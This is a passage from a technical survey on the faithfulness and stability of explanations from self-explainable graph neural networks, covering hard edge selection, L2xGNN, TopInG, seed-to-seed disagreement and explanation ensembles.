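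Concrete sampling is another name for the Gumbel–sigmoid trick. Its general form divides the noisy output by a temperature T before applying the sigmoid. With no noise, an output of 0.85 gives a mask value of 0.70 at T = 1 and 0.9998 at T = 0.1, so a low temperature makes the mask almost hard. But the sigmoid's slope with respect to the output falls from 0.21 to about 0.002. Researchers therefore have to balance a harder mask against a more useful gradient, unless they combine the low-slope forward pass with a straight-through estimate.

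Sampling each edge independently also cannot guarantee that the subgraph has a fixed size or is connected. If each of 30 edges has a 0.2 probability of being kept, the model keeps six on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the kept edges may lie in different parts of the graph.

### Perturb and solve

Serra and Niepert (2022), in *L2xGNN*, avoid this by letting a solver choose the whole subgraph at once. One training step of their model works as follows:

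1. A GNN reads the full graph and gives each edge a weight, the inner product of its two node vectors.
2. The model adds random noise to the weights. A solver then finds the subgraph with the highest total weight among all those with k edges.
3. A second GNN passes messages along the selected edges only and predicts the label.
4. Backpropagation estimates how the loss would respond to a change in each edge's mask value. The model shifts each weight by −λ times this slope, and the solver runs again with the same noise.
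5. The gradient for the weights is the first selection minus the second, divided by λ.

In the four-edge example with k = 2, λ = 10 and no noise, the first selection is 1, 1, 0, 0. Suppose the slopes are 0, 0.02, −0.02 and 0, so the loss would fall with less of the second edge and more of the third. The shifted weights are then 0.90, 0.41, 0.80 and 0.20, and the second selection is 1, 0, 1, 0. Subtracting the second selection from the first and dividing by 10 gives 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0. Gradient descent subtracts this, so it lowers the second weight and raises the third.

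With λ = 0.1, the weights would move by only 0.002, to 0.608 and 0.602, so the solver would return the same two edges and the gradient would be zero. A larger λ makes a nonzero gradient more likely, but it compares the current selection with one computed from weights that have moved further. Serra and Niepert choose λ from 10, 100 and 1,000.

The solver can also require a connected subgraph. It then starts with the heaviest edge and repeatedly adds the heaviest edge that touches the selection, until it has k edges. After training, the model drops the noise and uses the solver's best subgraph for both the prediction and the explanation.

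Hard selection reduced accuracy only slightly in these experiments. Serra and Niepert compared three standard GNNs with and without the connected selection on six data sets, and accuracy fell by no more than about one point in any of the 18 cases. The unconnected version lost about seven points on IMDB-B, a set of social networks, with two of the three GNNs. But every model kept between 40 and 70 per cent of each graph's edges, so the comparison does not cover small explanations.

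Serra and Niepert call L2xGNN's explanations faithful by design. They define a faithful explanation as a much smaller subgraph whose structure alone determines the message passing, and L2xGNN satisfies this definition by construction. However, a node that has lost all its edges is still included in the final sum, so it can still affect the prediction, as in soft-mask models.

### When a small change swaps an edge

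How far can the scores move before the selected set changes? Let s(k) be the k-th highest score and s(k+1) the next one. Take any edge a that the model keeps and any edge b that it drops. Then a's score is at least s(k) and b's is at most s(k+1). If no score moves by more than e, a loses at most e and b gains at most e, so after the change

score of a − score of b ≥ s(k) − s(k+1) − 2e

If the gap s(k) − s(k+1) is larger than 2e, the right side is positive, so every kept edge still ranks above every dropped edge and the selected set does not change.

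In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this rule for a system that retrieves documents from a language agent's memory. The proof uses only the scores, so it applies to edges too. They also prove that any item entering or leaving the selection must have had a score within 2e of the k-th score. An unstable cut therefore affects only borderline edges, though there may be many of them.

If four edges have scores of 0.90, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.20 and k = 2, the gap between the second and third scores is 0.01. The selection is guaranteed to stay the same only if every score changes by less than half that gap, or 0.005. If the second score falls by 0.01 and the third rises by 0.01, the soft mask changes by only 0.02 in total, but the selection changes from the first and second edges to the first and third. The two selections share one of the three edges that appear in either, so their Jaccard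 overlap is 1/3.

With the hard mask, the classifier's input changes just as abruptly. If each edge carries a message of 10, the soft mask passes 6.1 along the second edge before the change and 6.0 after it, while the hard mask passes 10 before and 0 after.

With the same scores, the selection would be far more stable at k = 3. The cut would fall between 0.60 and 0.20, so the selection would stay the same if every score shifted by less than 0.20, which is 40 times the tolerance at k = 2. The stability of a hard mask therefore depends as much on where the cut falls as on how steady the scores are.

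Top-k selection is especially unstable when the cutoff falls among background edges. If 24 background edges have scores drawn uniformly at random between 0.65 and 0.75, the average gap between neighbouring scores is about 0.004, so score shifts larger than 0.002 can typically change which edges are selected.

The rule gives a sufficient condition for stability, so the selection may stay the same even when the condition fails. For example, two training runs can give very different scores and still select the same edges if the same k edges rank highest in both. A similar rule applies to selection by a fixed threshold. If no score changes by more than e, only edges with scores within e of the threshold can change status.

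A gap between edge weights protects the selection less when the subgraph must be connected, because the search in L2xGNN makes a series of choices and each needs its own gap. Suppose k = 6 and the molecule is biphenyl, which has two benzene rings joined by a bond. The heaviest bond in the first ring has a weight of 0.90, the heaviest in the second has 0.89, all the other ring bonds have 0.80, and the joining bond has 0.30. The search starts at the 0.90 bond and selects the whole first ring. If the two highest weights trade places, it selects the whole second ring instead, and the overlap with the original selection drops from 1 to 0. To guarantee the same result, the chosen edge's weight must exceed the runner-up's by more than 2e at every step.

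### The effect of a wrong k

Even an extractor that always finds the evidence can give unstable explanations if k is too large. Suppose a graph has 25 edges, six of which form a house, and k = 10. The house fills six places, and the extractor has to fill the other four from the 19 background edges. If those edges affect neither the label nor the loss, the choice is arbitrary.

If two training runs each select their four edges outside the house at random from 19, they share 4 × 4 / 19 = 0.84 of those edges on average. Together with the house, that makes about 6.84 shared edges out of 13.16 distinct ones, an overlap of about one half. In 35 per cent of pairs, the runs share only the house, and the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. With k = 6, both runs would have selected only the house, and the overlap would have been 1.

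L2xGNN's results on BA-2Motifs closely resemble this example. Its connected version found 90 per cent of the motif's edges, but only 50 per cent of the edges it selected belonged to the motif. The motifs have five or six edges, so the model must have selected about ten of the roughly 25 edges in each graph. With that many edges selected, even a perfect ranking could not have raised precision much above 55 per cent.

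Serra and Niepert cite the small standard deviations of these scores, such as 0.8 points for precision, and describe the explanations as constant regardless of the input. But the deviations are for average scores over five splits of the data. Two models can both have a precision of 50 per cent while filling the spare places with entirely different edges, so similar averages do not show that the models selected the same subgraph.

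An extractor may fill the spare places consistently across runs. Edges next to the house have node vectors that already contain information about it, so they may regularly rank just below the house's own edges. The overlap between runs would then be high, but the explanation would still contain four edges that the prediction does not need.

If k is too small, the model has to leave out some of the evidence. With k = 4, two runs that each keep four of the six house edges at random overlap by 0.52 on average, about the same as with k = 10. Low overlap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether k is too large or too small.

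Cutting one edge can even turn evidence for one class into evidence for another. In BA-2Motifs, one class has a house motif and the other has a five-node cycle. The house is itself a five-node cycle with a sixth edge across it, where the roof meets the walls, so a model with k = 5 that drops this edge selects the other class's motif. A very small k can also leave too few edges to hold much more than a code for the label.

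Test accuracy is a poor guide to the right k. Serra and Niepert varied the share of edges kept on two data sets and concluded that accuracy suffers only when the share is small. Even that effect is barely visible on the original MUTAG. GIN classified 78.2 per cent of molecules correctly with 20 per cent of edges, 76.0 with 70 per cent, and 80.3 with 90 per cent, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points. They nevertheless chose each model's share by validation accuracy, which gave the three GNNs shares of 60, 50 and 40 per cent on this data set. If different training runs chose their own shares in this way, their subgraphs would differ in size even if the runs ranked the edges identically.

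### Evidence that varies in size and shape

No single k can be right if the evidence differs from graph to graph. In *TopInG*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example from drug chemistry, where an aromatic ring may cause a biological activity in one molecule and a sulfonamide group may cause the same activity in another. They argue that earlier self-explainable GNNs implicitly assume that the evidence is nearly the same in every graph of a class.

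Their model, TopInG, tries to open a gap between the scores of the evidence and those of everything else. The loss is

L = CE − α · D + β · P

where CE is the classification loss, D measures how much the evidence and the rest differ in structure, and P penalises scores that do not fall into two clusters.

To compute D, the model builds the graph by adding edges from the highest score to the lowest, and records when connected pieces appear and merge and when cycles close. This technique is called persistent homology. If the house edges score highly, the house's cycles close before any cycles in the background. The model summarises these records separately for the two parts, and D is a distance between the summaries over the data set. The exact distance is too hard to compute, so Xin and colleagues use a lower bound.

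P compares the scores with a mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0.25 and 0.75, whereas GSAT's penalty pulls every edge's score towards the same value r. If the scores settle at the two centres, a cut at 0.5 selects the same edges as long as each score shifts by less than 0.25. The cut should be a threshold, because a fixed k could still split one of the clusters.

Xin and colleagues measured explanation AUC over five seeds. The table below shows the results with GIN as the underlying network. In the first two data sets, the evidence involves houses, grids, or both.

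| Data set | GSAT | GMT-lin | TopInG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-HouseOrGrid | 83.6 | 74.4 | 88.6 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid | 92.9 | 76.1 | 95.4 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| Benzene | 91.6 | 83.9 | 98.2 |
| Mutag | 99.4 | 99.9 | 95.8 |

TopInG led on all of these except Mutag. In another synthetic test, Xin and colleagues made the evidence increasingly varied. GSAT and GMT-lin deteriorated sharply, while TopInG stayed much steadier. However, a method does not have to be self-explaining to handle varied evidence, since the post hoc explainer MAGE reached 99.9 on BA-HouseOrGrid.

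The contrast was greater with CIN++, a network that treats cycles as units alongside nodes and edges. On BA-HouseOrGrid, TopInG's AUC was 100.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, while GSAT's was 69.3. AUC usually reveals little about agreement between seeds, but to get a perfect score, all five runs must have ranked the evidence above everything else. Cutting each ranking at the right place would therefore give the same subgraph every time. Finding that place remains a problem, and the result comes from synthetic graphs.

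An ablation on BA-2Motifs shows that the two-cluster penalty affects classification accuracy as well as the explanation. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 100 to 53 per cent, close to chance for two classes, though the AUC was still 93.2. Without D, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the AUC was 97.9.

Xin and colleagues also prove that the correct subgraph is the unique optimum of their loss, provided that it has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and that removing any part of it loses information about the label. However, the theorem holds only if each graph also has just one correct subgraph. In biphenyl, each ring has six of the 13 bonds between carbon atoms and meets both conditions, but the two rings cannot both be the unique optimum. Requiring a single correct subgraph excludes the cases in which retraining is most likely to change which subgraph is selected.

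TopInG's classifier also receives structural summaries of both the highlighted subgraph and its complement. A clear gap in the scores makes the explanation easier to identify, but the prediction may still depend on the complement.

### Forcing the scores to zero

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether hard masks make existing models more faithful. They took models with soft masks and replaced the scores with zeros and ones when computing the prediction, but used the soft scores for the gradient, as in a straight-through estimator. They retrained each model with five seeds. The data sets include BAMultiShapes and Motif-Size, which resembles Motif2 but has more kinds of base graph. Accuracy is in per cent, and the faithfulness score is multiplied by 100.

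| Model and data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Faithfulness, soft | Faithfulness, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT on BAMultiShapes | 100 | 98 | 35 | 21 |
| GSAT on Motif2 | 92 | 53 | 61 | 24 |
| GSAT on Motif-Size | 90 | 54 | 60 | 22 |
| GSAT on BBBP | 79 | 71 | 27 | 31 |
| RAGE on BAMultiShapes | 96 | 97 | 33 | 46 |
| RAGE on Motif2 | 83 | 85 | 64 | 65 |
| RAGE on Motif-Size | 74 | 78 | 63 | 65 |
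| RAGE on BBBP | 82 | 84 | 33 | 46 |
| GISST on BBBP | 84 | 83 | 23 | 19 |

RAGE benefited in every case, gaining 13 points in faithfulness on both BAMultiShapes and BBBP. GSAT nearly stopped working on Motif2 and Motif-Size. An accuracy of 53 per cent is better than guessing on these three-class tasks, but training accuracy was also only about 50 per cent, so the model had failed to learn the task rather than failing to generalise to new graphs. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of gradient-based learning with exact zeros, and suggest more advanced techniques such as L2xGNN's.

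This failure does not always occur, even with GSAT. In a separate experiment on Motif2, with different training settings and new bases in the test graphs, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75 to 86 per cent, although faithfulness fell from 58 to 42. For LECI on CMNIST, hard scores raised both accuracy, from 26 to 34 per cent, and faithfulness, from 48 to 57.

Across both experiments, faithfulness rose in six of 17 cases and fell in 11, even though hard selection closes an obvious leak. The boundary rule may be one reason. The sufficiency test alters the complement, which slightly shifts the extractor's scores. Under a soft mask, this changes the classifier's input only slightly, but under a hard mask, another edge may replace a borderline one. CIGA's results are consistent with this explanation, since it already uses top-k selection and was the least faithful of the three models compared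 on both Motif2 and CMNIST.

The scoring may also have put hard masks at a disadvantage. A hard mask gives every edge a zero or a one, so it doesn't rank the edges within either group. If Azzolin and colleagues kept the same top percentages of edges from the hard masks as from the soft ones, part of each scored subgraph would have depended on the order of the edge list.

### No controlled comparison of stability

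Hard selection guarantees that no message crosses an unselected edge, which a soft mask cannot do. It also lets the explanation show exactly the edges the classifier used. Both properties help a reader check a prediction, and L2xGNN and RAGE show that a model can have them without losing accuracy. It is much less certain whether hard selection makes the subgraph less likely to reappear after retraining.

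Hard top-k selection might make explanations less stable across random seeds. An edge that the extractor drops early in training may receive little or no gradient, so a drop caused by the random seed can become permanent. Under a soft mask, the same edge would keep a small weight and could recover. However, a soft mask also needs a cutoff to produce a subgraph for display. If a soft and a hard model gave edges the same scores, a shift in scores near the cutoff would change the displayed edges equally in both, but only the hard model's prediction would change abruptly as a result.

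No published experiment seems to settle this by training the same model with soft and hard selection and comparing the subgraphs from different seeds. *L2xGNN* and *TopInG* report how closely the explanations match the marked evidence, and Azzolin and colleagues report accuracy and faithfulness. A fair test would keep the extractor, the data and the seeds the same, cut both kinds of mask to the same number of edges, and try several values of k. With only one value of k, low overlap could come from spare places in the explanation rather than from how the model was trained.

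## Whether retraining gives the same subgraph

A self-explainable GNN trained twice on the same molecules can reach almost the same accuracy both times but highlight different bonds in the same test molecule. The two runs may differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the training graphs and the noise in the sampled masks. Tai and colleagues concluded in their 2025 paper on redundancy that the explanations differ mainly because they contain edges that the prediction does not need.

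### Ten models for each design

They trained ten models with different seeds for each of four designs: GAT, which has no conciseness penalty, and CAL, SMGNN and GSAT, each with a different kind of loss. The underlying network was GIN or GCN. The data sets were BA-2Motifs, Benzene, Mutagenicity and 3MR, where the label depends on whether a molecule contains a ring of three atoms.

To compare two explanations of the same graph, they used the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that belong to one explanation but not the other:

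d(A, B) = |A ∪ B| − |A ∩ B|

If one model selects the six edges of a house and another selects four of them plus two background edges, the distance is 4.

The distance is zero for identical explanations, but it has no fixed upper limit. Two six-edge explanations with no edges in common have a distance of 12 and a Jaccard overlap of 0. Two 20-edge explanations that share 14 edges also have a distance of 12, but their Jaccard overlap is 0.54. Graph software also tends to store each edge once per direction, which can double the count. The distance is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same data set.

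The table shows results for GIN-based models. Accuracy and AUC are in per cent, with standard deviations over the ten seeds. Tai and colleagues reported the distances in their 2026 paper on self-consistency, and a later paper from the group gives the accuracy and AUC.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Explanation AUC | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN on BA-2Motifs | 95.5 ± 12.5 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 10.4 |
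| SMGNN on Mutagenicity | 89.5 ± 1.0 | 98.1 ± 0.4 | 12.7 |
| GSAT on Benzene | 91.5 ± 0.9 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 6.9 |
| GSAT on Mutagenicity | 92.4 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 10.1 |

The largest distance was 16.1, for SMGNN on Benzene, where the AUC was only 84.4. On Mutagenicity, accuracy and AUC hardly changed from seed to seed, but the explanations differed by 10 edges or more, so checking only those two scores would have missed the difference.

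Two masks can both have a high AUC and still be far apart, because AUC depends only on the ranking of the edges. Suppose two models both give the six house edges in a 30-edge graph a score of 0.95, but one gives the 24 background edges 0.2 and the other gives them 0.8. Both have a perfect AUC, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects six edges from the first mask and all 30 from the second, so the distance is 24. The overall size of the mask did vary between seeds. For CAL on Mutagenicity, the average edge score was 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

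SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs also varied a lot. Nine runs close to 100 per cent and one at about 58 would give the reported mean of 95.5 and standard deviation of 12.5. But the AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.4 over ten runs, so no single AUC can have been much below 98. If one run failed, it still ranked the motif above nearly all of the background, so its explanations would have looked fine even though it misclassified two graphs in five.

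### How arbitrary edges get into the mask

Tai and colleagues trace the disagreement to a conciseness penalty that is too weak. Suppose SMGNN has a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and the graph has 30 edges, six of them in a house:

1. The classification loss raises the scores of the house edges, because the classifier needs them to predict the label.
2. Each background edge with a score of 1 adds 0.1 / 30 = 0.003 to the loss. All 24 together add 0.08, about as much as lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.91. The penalty on any one edge is therefore tiny.
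3. Exchanging one background edge for another changes neither the penalty nor, if the classifier uses neither edge, the classification loss. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other.
4. The starting weights differ between seeds, so different background edges begin with high scores. If training stops before the small penalty has lowered them, each model ends up with its own selection.

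On BA-2Motifs, SMGNN's average edge score was above 0.54, although the motif has only about 22 per cent of the edges. Even if every motif edge scored 1, the background edges would still have to average about 0.4. SMGNN's penalty is lowest when background edges score 0, so training evidently left a lot of unneeded weight in the mask despite the penalty.

These edges also reduce plausibility when some of them score higher than the annotated ones. Redundancy can therefore explain the disagreement between seeds and part of the disagreement with the annotations. In a case study of five separately trained SMGNN models, the highlighted parts varied considerably and often included irrelevant structures.

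However, a model may still use edges outside the marked subgraph. On Mutagenicity, GAT classified 93.0 per cent of molecules correctly with an average score of 0.89, and SMGNN classified 89.5 per cent correctly with an average of 0.20. Some of the edges that SMGNN suppressed may have carried useful information that the annotations miss. If so, some edges that look redundant are informative, and models that weight them differently are relying on different evidence.

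### Whether a stronger penalty would fix it

Tai and colleagues argue that it is difficult to remove the spare edges by raising β, because the amount of relevant evidence differs between graphs and researchers choose β by validation accuracy.

Suppose molecule A has three relevant bonds out of 30 and molecule B has 12 out of 30. A mask that may keep 40 per cent of the bonds can include all of B's relevant bonds, but it can also include nine unneeded bonds in A. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent removes that excess, but the mask can then include only three of B's 12 relevant bonds. The model then misclassifies molecules like B, and the researcher goes back to 40 per cent because validation accuracy is higher there.

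This reasoning works for a limit on the mask's size, such as a fixed share of edges in top-k selection. It is less convincing for SMGNN's penalty, which penalizes every edge instead of setting a limit. In either molecule, an unneeded bond adds to the loss without improving the prediction, so for any positive β the loss is lowest when that bond's score is 0. Differences between molecules limit how high β can go before it removes evidence from B, but they do not explain why unneeded bonds would remain in A.

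Results on BA-2Motifs support this objection. The dataset's motifs all have five or six edges, so the evidence hardly varies in size, but SMGNN's explanations still differed by 10.4 edges between seeds.

A more likely reason for the leftover edges is that training doesn't reach the lowest loss. The extractor scores every edge with the same small network, so if a background edge and a house edge have similar node vectors, lowering the score of one also lowers the score of the other, which raises the classification loss. A stronger penalty lowers both scores further. That would fit the fall in SMGNN's accuracy to 81 per cent at β = 1 on this data set.

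The point about validation accuracy is better supported, since accuracy barely changes with β when the penalty is weak. If a researcher compared GAT and SMGNN on Mutagenicity by accuracy alone, the model with no penalty would score more than three points higher.

In GSAT, a stronger penalty does not clearly make explanations smaller, because it pulls edge probabilities towards the reference probability r rather than towards 0. On BA-2Motifs, at least, the penalty had been too strong, and Tai and colleagues later reduced β from 1 to 0.05 because this gave higher validation accuracy and consistently better results.

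There is also evidence that the spare edges can be removed without hurting accuracy. When Tai and colleagues fine-tuned SMGNN on Mutagenicity with an added self-consistency term, the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and the distance between seeds fell from 12.7 to 2.5, while accuracy rose from 89.5 to 91.2 per cent. So although redundancy is hard to remove by adjusting β, a model can be accurate without it.

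A small distance does not guarantee a useful explanation, though. Applying the same fine-tuning to GAT without a conciseness penalty reduced the distance on Mutagenicity to 0.04. The models agreed because they gave nearly every edge a score of 1, which doesn't help a chemist see which parts of the molecule matter. The models' AUC also fell from 91.7 to 81.8.

### Averaging the explanations

Tai and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the training loss alone. They train several models with different seeds and combine their explanations of each graph, which they call an explanation ensemble. With n models, the averaged score of an edge is

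m̄(i, j) = ( m₁(i, j) + m₂(i, j) + … + mₙ(i, j) ) / n

Edges that every model needs keep high scores, while edges that only one or two models happened to select get low ones.

Suppose that, in the same 30-edge graph, each model gives a score of 1 to the six house edges and to six background edges chosen at random. Over five models, each house edge averages 1. A background edge averages 0.25 and has about a 10 per cent chance of passing a cutoff of 0.5, which requires at least three of the five models to select it. The averaged explanation therefore contains the house and about 2.5 background edges, compared with six for a single model. The expected distance is 4.5 between two separate ensembles and 9 between two single models.

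The measured improvement was similar. For SMGNN, the distance fell from 10.4 to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.1 to 8.6 on Benzene and from 12.7 to 6.2 on Mutagenicity. However, two groups of five models drawn from the same ten usually share some models. If the researchers compared such groups, part of the agreement comes from comparing a model with itself, and ten newly trained models might agree less.

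Plausibility also improved, with SMGNN's AUC rising from 84.4 to 91.4 on Benzene and from 99.3 to 99.6 on BA-2Motifs, where it had little room to rise. Tai and colleagues report that ensembles also classified better. On BA-2Motifs, accuracy rose from 95.5 to 100 per cent for SMGNN and from 91.9 to 98.1 per cent for CAL. This would be expected if most of the lost accuracy came from an occasional failed run, since four good models can compensate for a bad one.

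Averaging removes only the errors that vary between models. If most models give an edge a high score because it is next to the house, its average stays high however many models are added. The ensemble's explanation would be stable but still contain an unneeded edge.

Five models also take about five times as much computation as one, both in training and afterwards, because explaining a new molecule means running all five extractors. This may be acceptable for a small GNN on molecules, but it gives up much of the convenience of a model that produces its own explanations.

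A more fundamental problem is that no model in the ensemble uses the averaged mask to make its prediction, because each classifier receives its own model's mask. If a researcher shows the averaged mask beside one model's prediction, the mask may omit edges that the model used.

This matters most in an audit. Suppose four of five lending models use income and the fifth uses ethnicity. Averaging their explanations gives income a score of 0.8 and ethnicity 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.5 removes ethnicity. The displayed explanation is a fair summary of most of the models, but it would be badly misleading if the bank used the fifth. Even if the bank took a vote of all five, the fifth model could decide a close case.

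It is also unclear how to measure the faithfulness of an averaged mask. Fid−, for example, is defined for one model and one explanation. A researcher could feed the averaged mask to each of the five classifiers, but none of them was trained on such masks.

Tai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, try to solve both problems by distillation, training one model to reproduce the outputs of several others. This model learns the ensemble's consensus but needs only one pass to explain a graph. It also has its own mask and prediction, so Fid− applies again. But a model can learn to output the consensus mask without relying on the edges in it, as the manipulated models of Azzolin and colleagues did with human annotations. A distilled model therefore needs the same faithfulness tests as any other.

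### Noise around a shared core, or different evidence

Averaging explanations across retrained models makes sense if the models all rely on the same evidence and differ only in what else they use. But they may instead rely on different parts of the graph that predict the label equally well.

In the biphenyl example, either of the two six-bond rings is enough for the prediction. Suppose the training seed determines which ring a model uses, and each explanation contains only that ring. No explanation then has a redundant bond, but the distance between two models' explanations is 0 if they use the same ring and 12 if they use different rings. The average is 6 if both rings are equally likely.

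The selected subgraph can still change when explanations are averaged over an ensemble of five models. If three models use the left ring and two use the right, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and a cutoff of 0.5 selects the left ring. Another five models may produce the opposite majority. The average distance between two such ensembles is still 6, so averaging has not reduced it. Without a cutoff, a reader sees both rings highlighted and may think that the models need both, when each uses only one.

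Whether the halved distances in the experiments rule this out depends on how one computes them. In the biphenyl example, the average distance falls from 6 to about 3 if one adds up the differences between the soft scores instead of applying a cutoff. Either noise or alternative evidence can therefore produce the same improvement.

The BA-2Motifs results are good evidence that the retrained models share a core of edges. All ten SMGNN models ranked the motif above nearly all of the background, so the 10.4 edges on which they disagree must lie mostly in the background. The high AUC on Mutagenicity suggests the same for molecules whose marked groups are correct. These results show that the models agree on which edges rank highest, but they don't prove that each classifier relies on those edges.

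The Benzene results are harder to interpret. SMGNN had its lowest AUC there, its largest distance between seeds and its largest gain from averaging. Noise would explain all three, but so would molecules with several rings. If the annotation marks every ring and each model highlights only one, a single model gets a poor AUC because it misses the others. Averaging models that highlight different rings would then raise the AUC. The ensemble would look more correct than its members, even though no single model used all the evidence it shows.

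Zhao, Luo and colleagues point out in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* that most post hoc explainers search for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, but a model may give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, a model might detect houses and label every other graph "cycle". For a graph with a cycle, almost any fragment without a house preserves the label, so a search that checks only the label can return any of these fragments, depending on where it starts.

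*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures the effect by running each explainer five times and comparing the six highest-scoring edges. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic data set of trees with small grids attached, the average structural Hamming distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Two sets of six edges at a distance of 4.39 share about 3.8 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.46.

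That paper's remedy is to compare internal vectors as well as labels. An extra term in the explainer's loss favors subgraphs for which the GNN computes a vector similar to the original input's. In the model that detects houses, this could exclude fragments that get the label "cycle" but have quite different vectors from the whole graph. One version, which compares the vectors using reference points called anchors, reduced GNNExplainer's distance to 2.21 and PGExplainer's to 0.13. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), a version based on a mixture of Gaussians reduced GNNExplainer's distance slightly further, to 2.13, and PGExplainer's to the same 0.13.

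The disagreement in these experiments came from randomness in the explainers, not from differences in what the models had learned. When an explainer returns two different subgraphs for one trained GNN, at least one may be wrong about what the GNN used. When two separately trained self-explainable GNNs return different subgraphs, both may be right, because each classifier was trained on the output of its own extractor and may have learned to use it. Zhao and colleagues' work therefore shows that more than one subgraph can preserve a label, but it does not show how often separately trained models rely on different ones.

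A direct test would start with the edges that all ten models select for a graph. If every model keeps its prediction when given only those edges, they are sufficient for all ten models, and the remaining differences are probably noise. If some predictions change, the next step is to take pairs of models and test each model on the other's subgraph. If deleting model A's subgraph changes A's prediction but not B's, and deleting B's subgraph changes B's prediction but not A's, the two models rely on different evidence. These tests have the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs, so they need random subgraphs of the same size as a baseline.

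If the models share a core, averaging their masks is a reasonable way to find it. If they rely on different evidence, it is more informative to show each subgraph and how many models selected it. For example, if six of ten models use biphenyl's left ring and four use the right, those counts describe the models accurately, while an averaged mask with 0.6 on the left ring and 0.4 on the right suggests a preference that none of them has.

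## Whether the same model repeats its own explanation

Checking whether a model repeats its own explanation is simpler than comparing retrained models because it requires only one trained model. A researcher feeds the explanation back in as a new input and sees whether the model selects the same edges again. The check needs no annotations, and the model does not change between the two passes.

### The second pass

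Let M₁ be the mask that the extractor e gives for the whole graph G. The second pass runs the same extractor on the masked graph:

M₁ = e(G)

M₂ = e(G ⊙ M₁)

The symbol ⊙ means that each edge is multiplied by its score. The usual measure of self-consistency is the average absolute difference between the two masks. Suppose three edges score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the first pass and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on the second. The differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.13. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first explanation has two edges and the second has one.

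Tai and colleagues plotted first-pass scores against second-pass scores for GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT on BA-2Motifs. The scores of motif edges barely changed, and most of the changes were in some of the background edges. They found the same pattern for SMGNN and GSAT on the three molecular data sets.

### Equal predictions and equal masks

Tai and colleagues link this test to faithfulness with an implication:

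f(R) = f(G) ⟹ e(R) = e(G)

A model can make the same prediction from its explanation R as from the whole graph, yet extract a different explanation from R. Suppose the first pass, on the whole graph, selects a house and four background edges, and the second, on R, selects only the house. If the classifier needs only the house, it predicts "house" both times, although the masks differ.

The reverse implication holds when the model applies both masks to the original graph, because if M₂ equals M₁, the classifier receives the same input twice and has to make the same prediction. (If the model applied the second mask on top of the first, a soft weight of 0.7 would become 0.49, and the prediction could change.) Training a model to repeat its mask is therefore a reasonable way to improve Fid−.

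However, a good Fid− is only one part of faithfulness. If a mask gives every edge a score of 1, the second pass returns the same mask because its input is the original graph. An extractor can also select the same irrelevant node both times, so a second pass may not reveal the label codes that Azzolin and colleagues described.

### Why some scores move

An edge's score depends partly on the surrounding edges, and the first mask changes their weights. In the row A–B–C, one unmasked round gave A a value of 3 and B a value of 7. With weights of 0.9 on A–B and 0.1 on B–C, A gets 2.8 and B gets 3.3. The extractor then scores A–B from 2.8 and 3.3 instead of 3 and 7, so the score can change even though the model's parameters are the same.

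Tai and colleagues identify this change of surroundings as the direct cause of self-inconsistency. To explain why it affects only some edges, they propose that, in a trained model, some edges have a signal of their own that keeps their score high, and others have one that keeps it low. The remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores change when the mask changes their surroundings.

They suggest that the signal comes from something masking does not change, such as the features of the edge's two nodes. This is plausible for molecules, where a nitrogen atom is still nitrogen after masking, but it cannot be right for BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have the same features.

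A simpler explanation for BA-2Motifs is that the mask mostly preserves the edges around a house edge. Suppose all nodes start at 1 and each node adds its neighbours' values to its own. One node has three edges that each score 0.95, and another has three that each score 0.4. On the first pass, without the mask, both nodes get a value of 4. On the second, where each neighbour's value is multiplied by the edge's score, the first node gets 3.85 and the other gets 2.2. Neighbouring edges with high scores therefore help preserve one another's scores.

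The sigmoid also makes extreme scores look steady. If the MLP's output falls from 4 to 3, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.95. An equal fall in output from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.38. Scores near 1 would therefore change less than scores near 0.5 even if masking changed the MLP's outputs equally. Comparing the outputs before the sigmoid would separate this effect from a real difference between the edges.

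Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from how the scores behave, and that their account is not a causal proof.

### What a stronger penalty does

The conciseness penalty limits a mask's total score. Suppose a 30-edge graph has six house edges that score 0.95, ten background edges that score 0.05, and 14 more background edges whose scores depend on their surroundings and average 0.5. The total is 13.2. If the penalty reduces the total to 8, the house edges can still contribute 5.7, but the 24 background edges must average about 0.1. If it reduces the total to 4, the house edges' scores must fall too.

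Tai and colleagues also state this as a theorem, which gives a budget large enough for the mask to fit with a chosen probability q. In the formula, each edge that depends on its surroundings counts as

c = μ + ½ √( q / (1 − q) )

where μ is the average score of those edges. But no edge can score more than 1, and for any q of 0.8 or more, c is at least 1. The theorem then requires at least as much budget as if all these edges had the highest possible score. The simple arithmetic of the example is more informative.

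To test the idea, they trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different penalty weights β. For each edge, they compared the change in its score between passes with the average change in the scores of neighbouring edges. A high correlation suggests that an edge's score depends on its surroundings.

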